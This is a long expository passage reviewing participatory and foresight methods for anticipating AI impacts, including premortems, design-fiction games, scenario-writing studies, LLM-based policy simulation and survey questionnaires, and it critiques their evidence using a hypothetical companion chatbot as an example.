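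The silent writing reduces production blocking, and the announcement reduces evaluation apprehension by making it the group's task to find flaws. In one of Klein's examples, a team was building software for military planners. During the premortem, a member who had said nothing in a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would not easily fit on some laptops in the field, so users would wait hours for results they needed quickly. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

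Klein supports the method with one experiment, published by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington in 1989. According to Klein, it found that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that this is wrong. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might happen, but the researchers did not assess how good the reasons were, so the experiment does not show that the method improves foresight.

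Collins describes the literature on premortems as thin and summarises two later experiments. In one, Veinott and colleagues (2010) had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, in five conditions. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced the students' confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or cons alone. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. After the students thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group, but Collins's summary does not show that the solutions justified the increase.

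Gallop and Bischoff (2016) measured the quality of the risks that teams identified. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. Teams that held a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed, and they suggested better changes to the plan. They were also more likely to name the serious surprises that had occurred in the real project behind the scenario. This last comparison is the closest to a test of foresight, because the judges knew how the real project had turned out. But it involved only one case and, given the team sizes, roughly twenty teams.

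*Premortem light* describes a trial in which teams used a shorter version of the premortem for half of their planning challenges and their usual method for the other half. With the premortem, they made better plans and fewer errors and were less prone to fixation, and the course took no longer overall. EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility, and judged them a much better way to elicit risks. However, the group had picked the site because its premortems already had a good reputation.

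In a premortem for a companion chatbot, the leader has to tell the group what kind of failure to explain. If the leader says the company closed after a year because nobody subscribed, the group will give reasons to do with price and marketing. But the harms the company most needs to hear about may come from success, as when two million people talk to the chatbot every night and a coroner investigates the death of one of them. To draw out those harms, the leader should say that the chatbot sold well and that the company now regrets launching it. A premortem also leaves out benefits, so a company that needs both should hold a second round in which the group explains why the launch went well for users.

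Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, found that the exercise reduced overconfidence but made people more inclined to blame an imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck, instead of their own skill or effort. The company's engineers may write "the regulator changed the rules" or "users ignored the warnings". To detect this, the facilitator can sort the cards into causes the company could have changed and those it could not. If the second pile is much larger, the facilitator can ask, "What had we decided that made this worse?"

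Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems in government, worry about leaks and about participants using the exercise to weaken or delay a plan, so they have held theirs quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. That may help people speak frankly, but it leaves researchers no record of participants' reasoning to study or check later. A reasonable compromise would be to collect responses on unsigned cards and type them up without names.

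### Judgment Call

*Judgment Call the Game* (Ballard, Chappell and Kennedy, 2019) presents a card game that lets technology teams criticise a product as somebody else, by writing fictional reviews from its users' point of view. The game combines design fiction with value sensitive design, an approach that takes human values into account throughout the design of a technology.

Everyday Ethics' *Judgment Call The Game* describes a game that uses a deck of cards, including wild cards, along with index cards, pens and a whiteboard. The team first chooses a real product or a fictional scenario, then lists the direct stakeholders, the indirect stakeholders and the people the product excludes. Each player draws a rating card, a stakeholder card and a card with one of Microsoft's ethical principles, such as fairness or privacy. The player then writes a review as that stakeholder, giving the rating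 and addressing the principle on the cards.

Suppose the engineer draws a two-star rating, the daughter as reviewer and privacy as the principle. The engineer might write: "Dad told it about his fall and didn't tell me. The company says his chats are confidential, and I suppose they should be. I would still have driven down." The engineer has described a conflict between the father's privacy and his safety that a heading such as "privacy risks" in an impact assessment might have hidden. Another player who draws five stars and the same principle has to work out why someone would be grateful for the confidentiality.

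Drawing the ratings at random makes sure that somebody writes about benefits, even in a pessimistic team. Because the ratings are random, the number of good and bad reviews doesn't show what the players believe, so the analyst's data are the reasons given in the reviews. To find out which of these reasons the players hold themselves, the facilitator can ask each writer afterwards whether they expect any real user to have that experience.

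Reviews also tend to miss slow changes and effects on people who have never heard of the product, because people review things that have happened to them and that they have noticed. The caller who finds the helpline closed would not know to blame a chatbot. Govers and colleagues make the related criticism that this game and similar formats helped teams find dilemmas, risks and benefits but did not cover all the impacts and remedies that an impact assessment needs. In a weak round, the reviews would fit any app. If someone could replace "chatbot" with "food delivery" without changing anything else, the players have written about the principle on the card rather than the person.

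### The Black Mirror Writers' Room

In the Writers' Room, participants plot their own episode of *Black Mirror*, a series in which each episode follows one technology to an unpleasant conclusion. Klassen and Fiesler, in *Run Wild a Little With Your Imagination*, describe it as a teaching exercise for speculating about the future harms of present technologies. Dozens of instructors have used it in both technical computing and ethics classes.

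Mozilla's *The Black Mirror Writers' Room* outlines a session led by Casey Fiesler. Participants choose an existing technology that troubles them and imagine its next stage. They then choose the protagonist and plot that would best show what could go wrong. They write a plot summary, short enough to share with people who were not there, and mock it up to look like an entry for a real episode. Finally, they ask what people could do now, through regulation, design or social change, to avoid that future.

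The company's participants might start with the messages that the chatbot sends to users who have been away for a day. They might then imagine insurers offering older customers a discount for talking to a chatbot every night, because regular conversation makes it easier to spot illness. In their story, the widower meets a woman at a bowls club and starts skipping his nightly chats. His premium goes up, so he begins talking to the chatbot in her bathroom with the taps running. Participants can easily draw remedies from the plot, such as a ban on selling usage data to insurers or a setting that keeps no record of when somebody last logged in.

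The plot works because each step is believable and the insurer has a decent motive. But the format steers people towards dystopia, since the instructions ask for negative consequences and participants already know what an episode looks like. In an essay for How We Get To Next, Fiesler mentions that most students know of *Black Mirror* and that the course typically uses at least one episode. The series therefore serves as a prompt, and some of what participants write may be recalled from it. People can resist this tendency, as the Black women and femmes who pitched episodes to Klassen and colleagues did.

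The pull toward dystopian plots may be welcome in a classroom. *Black Mirror Pedagogy* describes two activities that deliberately use dystopian fiction to help students develop "technoskeptical imaginations". In an elicitation exercise, however, it distorts the results, because people who write frightening plots do not necessarily fear or expect the events in them. Participants are also likely to choose dramatic harms over slow or dull ones, such as a chatbot that gives slightly worse advice in Welsh.

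The facilitator can ask why the characters keep using the product. If the group has no answer, the plot is implausible, because real customers would have cancelled. The facilitator can also count the steps that depend on someone acting from pure malice or on nobody noticing for years. If most of the plots fail these tests, a second round can use a different brief, such as an episode in which the technology mostly helps but one person is harmed as a result. This will show whether participants had ideas that didn't fit the genre. In another of Fiesler's classroom exercises, students work out rules for robots, which brings out conflicts between stakeholders and questions of liability and power without a catastrophe.

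### Trying out two futures

In all of these formats, people say what they or others would do. A fictional product lets the organisers watch what people do with it, although one product shows only one future. Salovaara and Vahvelainen (2025), in *Triangulating on Possible Futures*, had the same people use prototypes from two contrasting futures.

The researchers recruited 13 people from business and entrepreneurship groups at a university in Finland. Each participant imagined being a freelancer five to ten years from now who works for one investment company in the morning and another in the afternoon. At each company, participants read 18short news articles and judged whether each would raise a company's share price, lower it or leave it unchanged. They were also shown judgements with short explanations, presented as an AI system's, which the researchers had prepared in advance with 3 of the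 18 wrong. The researchers varied which company came first, and interviewed participants after each half of the day and again at the end.

In the MyData future, the AI's purpose was to help the worker. Participants could form their own opinion before asking for the AI's, write private notes and compare their judgements with those of colleagues. In the CorpoCapitalist future, workers were there to train the AI, whose judgement was always on the screen. Participants rose in a ranking when they disagreed with it and explained why.

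| Measure | MyData | CorpoCapitalist |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to using the system (1 to 7) | 5.52 | 4.79 |
| Fit with preferred way of working (1 to 7) | 5.03 | 4.56 |
| Significance of the task (1 to 7) | 4.13 | 4.03 |
| Participants who felt they had a high level of control | 9 | 4 |
| Agreement with the AI when it was right | 69% | 75% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | 56% | 59% |

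Only the differences in attitude (p = 0.01) and control (p = 0.03) were statistically significant, and the evidence for the difference in control is weaker than its p-value implies. The test for control counts only the people who changed their answer between the two futures. Even if exactly five people did, all in the same direction, an exact version of the test would give p = 0.06.

The interviews and observations were more informative. In both futures, participants were generally positive, 12 of the 13 saw the AI as an opportunity and not a threat, and participants found ways to stop its judgement from influencing their own. Other findings were specific to one future. With the MyData prototype, participants used the AI for a second opinion and talked about learning. With the other prototype, they used the AI's explanations as summaries of the articles, treated the ranking as a game and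 justified the work by the number of people that a better AI might affect. One participant admitted to being more critical because criticism earned points.

Salovaara and Vahvelainen argue that if they had studied only the MyData future, they might have taken the talk of learning as their main result and expected it wherever people work with AI. The second prototype showed that this talk depended on the design. They regard the findings shared by both futures as more broadly plausible because the two futures were nearly opposites.

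That argument is stronger for the differences than for the similarities. A finding may appear in both futures because it would appear in most futures, or because both prototypes used the same task, nearly the same screen and the same 13 people. Business students in their twenties might like almost any AI tool for investors. Salovaara and Vahvelainen acknowledge that an overlap may sometimes be an irrelevant coincidence. The differences are also hard to interpret, because the introduction told participants that one company saw its workers as a valuable asset and the other used them only until it could eliminate the AI's mistakes. Some of the preference for MyData may have come from that description rather than from using the prototype. Six participants also did not find it entirely plausible to judge share prices from isolated articles.

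The company could run a simple version in an afternoon. In one future, people pay for the chatbot and their conversations stay on their own phones. In the other, it is free, and the company uses the conversations to train its models and sell advertising. The eight participants spend twenty minutes with a mock-up of each product, then list its effects. Suppose they predict in both cases that the widower will ring his daughter less, but worry only about the free version keeping him up late. The first effect probably comes from having a machine to talk to, and the second from how the company earns its money, which it can change. To check whether the mock-ups add anything to the introduction, the facilitator can describe the two products to a separate group that never tries them and see whether it lists the same effects.

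Salovaara and Vahvelainen suggest two further designs, one that puts conflicting trends into a single prototype and one that keeps the technology but changes who uses it or where. Workshops held in different places could serve the same purpose as the second design. In their Global AI Dialogues, Hohendanner and colleagues gathered laypeople's views on generative AI through participatory workshops. Govers and colleagues describe these workshops as combining foresight with methods from technology assessment, the study of a technology's effects on society. Participants considered the future from the point of view of particular stakeholders, without help from AI.

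When organisers repeat a workshop in several countries, differences in the answers can come from the countries, the translation, the choice of examples or an argumentative facilitator. "Companion" can suggest a friend in one language and a paid carer in another. Organisers can check whether all the groups are discussing the same thing by asking each one to explain the use case in its own words before it starts. They can also have one facilitator lead sessions in two places, or two facilitators lead separate groups in the same town. If two groups in the same town differ as much as groups in different countries, the organisers have no good reason to attribute the differences between countries to nationality.

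## Asking people to write scenarios

A group exercise needs everyone present at once, and participants' ideas soon mix. The company could instead ask a hundred people to each write a short story at home about life with a companion chatbot. Nobody interrupts the writers or has to agree that their plots are plausible, and each writer has to follow an idea from its cause to its consequences.

In many scenario projects, participants only supply ideas, and specialists turn these into stories. *Co-Creating the Future with AI* criticises this because the writing remains a "black box" to the participants. A participant who writes the whole story decides who suffers, why, and whether anybody helps, which gives an analyst more of that person's reasoning to study.

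The researchers who compared lawyers' and citizens' stories about legal disputes had developed this task earlier. In *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024) named it scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning. Its main product is a written story about a technology and how people use it, and writers look for effects that nobody has yet recorded. They proposed the method because companies and experts usually decide which effects an impact assessment covers, and tend to favour those they can measure. *Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2026) explains the method at greater length, with practical guidance and replies to likely objections. The *Guidebook on Scenario-Based Sociotechnical Envisioning* describes its aim as imagining outcomes that can guide present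 decisions.

### The brief

The team developed its instructions in a study of generative AI and news, *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023), and adapted them for a study of personal chatbots, *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024). Both studies used online surveys with roughly the same steps.

1. Participants read a description of the technology, with examples of what it can do and its known limitations, such as inaccurate or biased output.
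2. They learn that a scenario needs a setting in time and place, characters with motives and goals, and a plot in which actions and events lead to some impact.
3. They set the story five years ahead in the society where they live, and draw on their own experience.
4. They learn that the story should be creative, believable and plausible, and that the best tenth will earn a small bonus.
5. They write about 300 words. The survey rejects anything under 1,000 characters and blocks pasting, to discourage people from using a chatbot.
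6. They answer questions about the story. The news study asked what could reduce the risks and who should be responsible, and the chatbot study asked why the impacts mattered to the writer.

Setting the story five years ahead gives a product time to spread but is close enough for writers to imagine it in their own surroundings. Writers who have to explain why a character acts must also give a cause for the harm. For the news study, the researchers tested the task in two workshops with more than 30 people and then online with 30 people in the Netherlands. Some of the online participants had trouble imagining characters unlike anyone they knew, so the final brief told people to write about a character from their own group, whether that was news consumers, content creators (including journalists) or technology developers.

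An organiser also has to decide whether writers may solve the problem they describe. The news brief did not rule this out, and many participants added remedies unprompted. Brave journalists who fight misinformation appeared often. Kieslich and colleagues take the remedies as a sign that the task made people think critically, but writers may also have added them because stories usually end with a resolution. A happy ending can make a harm look smaller than the writer believes it is. To get a clear account of the harm, the organiser can ask people to end the story once the harm has happened and ask for remedies in a separate question.

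A story of this kind about the companion chatbot might be set in Hull in December 2031. The widower has quarrelled with his daughter over whether to sell the house. Every night he tells the chatbot his side, and it agrees with him, because users who feel understood keep paying. By Easter he has stopped answering his daughter's calls, and she never finds out what he told the chatbot.

### From stories to a list of impacts

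An analyst turns stories into a list by marking each passage that describes an effect, giving it a short label and grouping related labels into themes. The widower's story might get the label "damaged family relationship" under the theme "well-being". In the news study, two of the three researchers separately labelled 30 stories, ten from each group of participants, and then agreed on a scheme. One of them labelled the rest, adding new labels where needed, and all three reviewed the result over three long meetings. The researchers reported no measure of how consistently two people would label the same story.

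Analysts can also count how many stories mention each effect, but a low count doesn't mean that few people worry about it. A writer with 300 words has room for perhaps two or three effects, and may choose the ones that make the best plot.

### Generative AI in the news

In August and September 2023, Kieslich and colleagues used Prolific to collect 156 stories from people living in the EU, 52 from each of the three groups. "Content creators" had worked in journalism, marketing, communications or creative writing, and "technology developers" could be anyone employed in information technology. An early trial had drawn too many people from poorer countries, where the fixed payment of £11 was worth more. The researchers therefore recruited evenly from countries with low, medium and high average salaries.

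They removed 20 off-topic stories and 17 that showed at least two warning signs of machine writing, such as a high score from an AI-text detector or a writing time under 20 minutes. This left 35 stories from news consumers, 41 from content creators and 43 from developers. The writers were mostly white and well educated, and 46 of the 119 lived in Poland or Portugal.

The researchers found fifty specific impacts, which they grouped into ten themes.

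| Theme | Example | Who wrote about it |
|---|---|---|
| Media quality | Errors and sensational stories crowd out careful reporting | All groups, in nearly every story |
| Politics | Fake videos mislead voters | All groups, very often |
| Labour | A journalist loses work to AI | All groups, often |
| Social cohesion | Friends and relatives become divided | All groups, often |
| Trustworthiness | Readers can't tell fact from fiction and turn away from the news | Especially news consumers |
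| Well-being | Fake images lead to harassment and depression | Mainly news consumers |
| Legal rights | A company uses an artist's drawing without permission | All groups, in a few stories |
| Education | Readers stop questioning what they see | All groups, in a few stories |
| Autonomy | A reader loses all sense of which source to follow | News consumers and developers, rarely |
| Security | Hackers attack a news organisation | Mainly developers, rarely |

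Kieslich and colleagues compared these stories with lists that experts had compiled from published research on language models and image generators. Both covered misinformation, deliberate misuse and security. The stories added the money worries and moral dilemmas of people who work in news, such as a writer torn between using an unreliable AI and doing slower research himself, but none mentioned the environmental harm of AI, which several expert lists include. The researchers acknowledge that their brief directed attention to the news, and they recommend using stories alongside expert methods.

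The comparison gives only limited support to their claim that stories can uncover unknown effects. The researchers note that threats to jobs were a common subject of public debate, and one of the expert lists they cite, by Solaiman and colleagues, already included labour and creativity. The stories mostly added detail about how a known kind of harm might affect a particular person.

The differences between groups are also hard to interpret. News consumers wrote more about well-being, but the researchers had told them to make a news consumer the main character, and a developer given the same instruction might have written about well-being too. To separate the effect of the writer's background from that of the character's role, the researchers would have had to assign some people a role other than their own, which participants in the online test had found difficult.

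### How the brief shapes the story

The news brief was to write about "risks or negative impacts", so the absence of positive stories doesn't show what participants thought of AI overall. For the chatbot study, the researchers asked 106 people in the United States to write about impacts of any kind. They counted 47 stories (44%) that included something desirable and 54 (51%) that included something undesirable.

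| | For individuals | For society |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable impacts | 47 stories (44%) | 5 stories (5%) |
| Undesirable impacts | 40 stories (38%) | 26 stories (25%) |

One story can count in several cells. The benefits included confidence, easier work and company for people with depression. Writers following the negative brief would have had no reason to mention these. Nearly all the benefits went to individuals, perhaps partly because a story needs a main character, which makes effects on one person easier to write about. But the writers described harms to society five times as often as benefits to society, so the story form cannot explain the whole pattern. They may have been familiar with plots about mass unemployment but known few about a society that chatbots had improved.

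The background information may also have influenced the stories. The chatbot description mentioned scheduling appointments and smart home devices, two of the most common everyday uses in the stories. Participants might have thought of these anyway, since chatbots already did both, but finding out would require a comparison group that wrote without the description. Kieslich and colleagues warn that biased instructions can produce equally biased stories.

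Writers' backgrounds had less clear effects. Of the white participants, 59% described something undesirable, compared with 44% of the others (p = 0.03, after allowing for age, income and other factors). But this was the only significant result among 18 such tests, and chance alone would produce about one. Together, the factors did not reliably predict who would write about harm (p = 0.43). Kieslich and colleagues rightly call the analysis exploratory.

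In *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) used the opposite of the negative brief. They ran five workshops between March 2024 and January 2025 with 43 experts in trust and safety, the work of protecting people from harmful content and behaviour online. Each workshop covered one field: child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, or violent extremism.

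The experts spent most of a six-hour day sharing experiences of generative AI, learning how it works, writing cards about changes they expected within one or two years, and discussing how attackers might use it. The researchers then asked them for an optimistic story, set two years ahead, in which generative AI reduced harm in their own field. They suggested including a setting, characters, plot or conflict. The experts wrote for about 15 minutes, then read their stories aloud and discussed them for about 45 minutes. The workshops produced 28 stories.

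Asking for optimism made sense because earlier research had paid less attention to how AI could help defenders, and people who deal with abuse every day could easily have spent the whole workshop on new attacks. The participants described AI that could find harmful content at scale, help with investigations, answer extremist propaganda, support victims and spare moderators some distress. To make such a success believable, a writer must also work out what it would require. In a story where AI catches a scam in time, for instance, somebody has to be responsible for warning the victim.

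The researchers had told the experts to be optimistic, so the stories are not evidence that they were. In discussion, participants called the new threats "alarming" and "terrifying". Kelley and colleagues' main finding is that generative AI empowers both attackers and defenders, but some of that balance may come from their agenda, which included a discussion of attackers and a story about defenders. They acknowledge that the design may have shaped what people said, but argue that open discussion and the participants' existing opinions counteracted this. The participants also knew that Google was involved, because the workshops took place in its offices.

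The shorter horizon probably suited people with urgent work. One participant complained that discussions of AI speculate too much when harm is already happening. Two years is close enough to plan for, but it may be too short to capture slow effects, such as those of a generation of teenagers learning small talk from chatbots.

The three studies differ not only in their briefs but also in subject, country, participants and setting, so comparing them cannot show how much the brief matters. The company could find out by giving a randomly chosen half of its writers a negative brief and the other half an optimistic one, then comparing the effects each half describes.

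### Rewriting a story as if a rule were in force

A story describes a chain of causes, so its readers can ask whether a new rule would break that chain. In the news study, participants said whether the story they had just written would change under a duty in the draft EU AI Act to disclose clearly when content came from generative AI. Of those who answered, 43 participants expected the duty to be highly effective, 23 partly effective and 23 not effective at all. Content creators were the most sceptical, with 29% expecting no effect, compared with 18% of developers and 15% of news consumers. The doubters thought readers would ignore the labels and malicious people would not comply. Some who expected a partial effect compared the labels to warnings on cigarette packets, which people get used to.

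In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, to write the scenarios. They had it write three stories about each of the fifty impacts from the news study, set in the United States in 2029. They told it not to reflect on the events, because reflection might have influenced readers. They then gave the model Article 50 of the final Act, which contains the transparency duty, and had it rewrite each story as if the law were in force. After checking whether the stories showed the intended impacts, they dropped 11 impacts and kept 117 pairs of stories.

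They then asked 234 people to read the original and rewritten stories and rate how severe the harm was, how plausible the story was, how many people the harm would affect and how much it would fall on vulnerable groups. Readers generally found the stories plausible. Their ratings suggested that the duty would reduce harms to labour and well-being but do little to reduce harms to social cohesion or security.

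The model needed the fifty impacts because its stories covered only a narrow range of harms without them. When the researchers asked only for harms to well-being, nine of its ten stories involved mental harm, two involved addiction, two involved damage to reputation and none involved physical harm. Human writers had described all four kinds of harm.

The result for labour should make readers cautious. A label does not stop an editor from replacing a reporter with AI, and the human writers who expected the duty to be highly effective mostly had fake news in mind. GPT-4 may have added a possible further step, such as readers choosing human journalism once they could identify it, but a rating of the finished story does not show whether that would happen. The stories also moved a European law to the United States, which adds more uncertainty.

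The widower's story shows that readers' ratings of a law can depend heavily on how a model rewrites the story. Suppose a new law requires companion chatbots to remind users every evening that they are talking to a machine. The model could write that the reminder startles the widower into phoning his daughter, or that he dismisses it because he always knew he was talking to a machine. Readers would probably rate the first version as a great improvement and the second as no improvement, though the law is the same in both.

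In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025), people without specialist knowledge read stories about harms and suggested who should do what, such as schools teaching digital literacy. A second survey asked people how much they agreed with each proposal and how high a priority it should be. The researchers then used language models to condense the results into one-page guides for policymakers.

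Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, combined these proposals with the rewriting method to search for promising sets of rules. They studied political manipulation, unemployment and media sensationalism, using three of the earlier GPT-4 stories for each. For political manipulation alone, people had suggested 31 actions. Since a set can include or leave out each one, there are 2³¹ possible sets, or just over two billion. The researchers used a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far. It scored each set of actions with this formula:

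F = αM − βC + γD

M is the average fall in harm when a model rewrites the stories as if the actions were in force, C is the cost and D is public support. The weights α, β and γ set how much each counts. To calculate M, the researchers gave a weight of 0.65 to the fall in severity and 0.35 to the fall in the number of people affected, both scored on five-point scales. If a rewritten story lowered the severity score from 4 to 3 and the score for people affected from 3 to 2.5, the fall in harm would be 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.825.

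The researchers rated each action's cost themselves, from 1 if existing budgets could cover it to 3 if it needed substantial new money. They gave a 4 to any action that at least one of them judged legally or technically unworkable. They agreed only moderately on these ratings. Support was the public's priority rating multiplied by its agreement rating, with a maximum of 21. News publishers disclosing their use of AI scored 19.74 for support and had the lowest possible cost rating. Government legal action against news organisations that spread fake news scored 13.92 for support, and at least one researcher judged it unworkable.

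The search picked only a few cheap and popular actions when the weights were equal, but many varied ones when harm reduction had the most weight. This could mean that harms need several remedies at once, or it may be easier for a model to write a happy outcome when it has more remedies to include. Barnett and colleagues present the results as a starting point for policymakers, who would still have to evaluate the options by other means.

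Both rewriting studies measure perceived effects in stories that a model wrote. People rated the stories in the 2024 study, but in the 2026 simulation a model adjusted to match people's ratings did most of the rating, because there were too many sets of rules for a panel to read all the rewritten stories. Barnett and colleagues say explicitly that their data concern perceived reductions in harm, not actual ones. Neither study included observations of actual newsrooms, voters or disclosure labels.

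### What a story adds to a list, and what it costs

A list might record the widower's case as "less contact with family". It would use the same words for a man so content with his chatbot that he forgets to call his family. The stories show that the two men need different remedies. A daily time limit might help the contented man, but the widower needs a chatbot that asks how his daughter sees the quarrel.

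The causes in the news stories varied in the same way. Misinformation spread because a politician wanted it to, because an editor failed to foresee a fault, or because a newsroom was under pressure to publish no later than its rivals. A ban on malicious use would address only the first of these causes. Stories also include local context. Some Polish participants connected AI disinformation with Russia's war against Ukraine, a connection that a general heading such as "political harm" would have hidden.

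A character's motives are not necessarily the writer's reasons, though, so the chatbot study's follow-up question was important. It asked participants to explain, in at least 50 words, why the impacts mattered to them and how the impacts related to their values. Someone who invents a greedy newspaper owner may also know nothing about newspaper owners, and added detail can make an event easier to believe without making it more likely.

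Writing a story takes longer than ticking boxes. Participants in the chatbot study took 45 minutes on average and earned $9.75, or about $13 an hour. Researchers then have to read the stories, and 119 stories of 300 words come to almost 36,000 words. Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that the method is expensive and gives no standard measure for comparing products, and argue that policymakers should require it because companies won't adopt it widely by choice. Their argument would be stronger with evidence that stories produce better material than a cheaper task, but none of these studies gave a comparison group the same 45 minutes to write a plain list with reasons.

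The task also favours people who write easily. An online panel leaves out people with few digital skills, and a bonus for the best stories rewards storytelling skill as well as insight. A carer who has watched ten families drift apart may write a duller story than a copywriter with no such experience. The company could type up a story that the carer tells aloud, or accept a few plain sentences about who did what and why.

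Writers short of time often borrow a plot, and characters such as the brave journalist and the scheming politician come from films and the news as much as from real life. Some unusual stories appear only once. One participant in the chatbot study, for example, wrote about people abandoning religion. Kieslich and colleagues suggest following up such cases with the people they concern, such as faith groups. For common plots, the organiser can ask each writer for a second version that takes nothing from films or the news.

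## Wording questions about benefits and harms

If the company doesn't have the time or money to collect a hundred stories, it can ask people directly what good and harm a companion chatbot could do, and have the answers within a day. The wording then matters more, because people filling in a form mostly answer the questions on it instead of choosing what to write about, as they would in a story.

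Many surveys about AI combine good and bad effects in a single question. Respondents in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rated AI from 1 ("Always an opportunity") to 7 ("Always a risk"), and those in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) used a similar scale to say whether the risks outweigh the benefits. The middle of such a scale is hard to interpret. Someone who answers 4 may expect AI to change very little, or may expect it to save some lives and ruin others. Someone who feels both relieved and guilty would probably also answer 4.

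A single scale can hide how many people see both benefits and risks. In *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), participants answered separate questions about the benefits and risks of system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot and that users rarely see. On each of seven topics, at least 93.5% recognised benefits and at least 67% recognised risks. If the same people answered both questions, then on each topic at least 60% must have recognised both.

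### The Particip-AI questions

*Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a much longer set of separate questions, designed so that people without specialist knowledge can help decide which AI systems get built. Participants name uses for present AI and for an imagined future AI, then choose one of these uses. They describe its benefits, the harms if somebody misuses it and the harms if it fails. They then describe the benefits and harms of *not* developing it, and judge whether anyone should develop it.

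The set below follows that sequence for the companion chatbot. The wording is adapted, and the answers come from an imaginary retired bus driver.

| Step | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What would you use a companion chatbot for today? | Practising what to say to the consultant |
| 2 | What would you use one for if it could do far more than it can now? | Somebody for my brother to talk to at night |
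| 3 | Which of these uses would you like to think about further? | My brother |
| 4 | If a company built this, what good could it do, and for whom? | He's been on his own since March. He'd have company at four in the morning |
| 5 | How could somebody misuse it, and who would suffer? | His grandson knows the code for his phone. He could read the lot and find out about the savings |
| 6 | What harm could it do if it didn't work properly? | He gets muddled when he has an infection. It chats away and nobody rings the doctor |
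| 7 | Suppose nobody built it. What good could come of that? | He might go back to the club |
| 8 | What harm could come of nobody building it? | He'd lie there with the radio on, same as now |
| 9 | Should somebody build it? | Yes |
| 10 | How confident are you? | Fairly |

Asking about misuse and failure separately draws out two harms that need different remedies. The company could stop the grandson by locking the chat history, but a lock would not help the chatbot detect confusion. A single question about harm might have drawn out only one of these answers, since people often stop once they have written something.

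The questions about not building the chatbot show what the respondent is comparing it with. The bus driver compares it with both the club and the radio, and it looks much better beside the radio. Another respondent might assume that a rival company would build the same thing anyway, so not building it would make hardly any difference to the brother. The company should say what "nobody built it" means, or ask people what they think would happen instead.

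The set also leans slightly against the chatbot, since steps 5, 6 and 7 invite reasons against it and only steps 4 and 8 invite reasons in favour. If an analyst counted the reasons on each side, the totals would partly reflect how many steps asked for each kind.

### What participants answered

Mun and colleagues collected responses from 295 people in the United States, who took a median of 25 minutes. The harms participants described included distrust in AI and in institutions, which the researchers consider a useful addition to experts' lists of harms. Participants also worried about techno-solutionism, or expecting technology to fix problems that need a different remedy. The bus driver's remark about the club is a mild example.

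In the end, 83% of participants thought that somebody should develop the use they had been considering. This figure doesn't measure public approval of AI, because participants thought of the uses themselves and then picked one to assess, and people are unlikely to propose something they find useless or repellent. A headline reporting the figure would omit that qualification. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) objects that published results are sometimes reduced to statements such as "AI is making the world more nervous", which leave out the trade-offs that respondents had in mind.

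A regression estimated how strongly each rating was associated with approval while holding the other ratings constant. The best predictor was the harm that participants saw in not developing the use, with a coefficient of 0.27. People who thought that others would suffer without the technology were more likely to want it. Taken at face value, this suggests that an impact assessment should always include the harm of not developing a use, which many leave out.

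But the questionnaire may have produced some of this result. Participants answered the questions about not developing the use just before giving their verdict, so those answers were freshest in their minds. The verdict question, as summarised in *Particip-AI*, also mentioned the harms of not developing the use but not the benefits of not developing it. Participants could reasonably have taken that as a hint about which of their answers to consider.

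The two answers also partly overlap in meaning. Saying "people will suffer if nobody builds this" is nearly the same as saying "somebody should build this", so we learn less from a strong link between them than from a link between approval and, say, fear of hackers. A participant who had decided in favour at step 3 might also have exaggerated the harm of going without it to justify that decision.

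Participants' answers also correlated with their general attitudes to AI. Someone enthusiastic about AI tends to expect large benefits, regret any delay and vote for development, even if none of these opinions causes the others. A regression can adjust for general attitudes only to the extent that the survey measures them accurately.

Changing the order of the questions would test whether order affected the answers. Mun and colleagues report no such variation and list question order among their limitations, so their data can't rule out an order effect. The finding is still a reason to ask people about not building a system, but it is not yet good evidence that they care more about the harms of not building one than about the harms of building it.

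Some participants (16.6%) saw no harm in not developing their chosen use. That is close to the 17% who did not vote for development, but the two groups may not be the same people, since someone can want a chatbot developed and still see no harm in not developing it. If most of the 16.6% voted against development, they alone could account for a good part of the regression result. The company could check this in its data by repeating the analysis without the people who answered "none".

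A proper test would randomly split the sample in half and ask for the verdict at the start in one half and at the end in the other. If approval is 83% in one order and 73% in the other, the company needs about 265 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. The whole Particip-AI sample was only slightly larger than one such half.

### Asking for the verdict first

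A later survey did ask for the verdict first, although not to test the effect of question order. In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, later published as *Why (Not) Use AI?*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) gave 197 people five short descriptions each, in random order. One group read about AI in five jobs, and the other about five personal uses related to health and food. For each use, people said whether it should be developed and how confident they were, then completed the sentence "[this AI] should be developed because..." or its opposite. They also named a condition that would change their mind and said whether they would use the system themselves.

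The researchers scored each yes as 1 and each no as −1, so their averages convert into percentages. An average of 0.66, for instance, means 83% said yes.

| Use of AI | Should be developed | Would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition optimiser | 93% | 85% |
| IT support specialist | 83% | 89% |
| Digital medical advice | 67% | 62% |
| Telemarketer | 63% | 46% |
| Primary school teacher | 38% | 43% |

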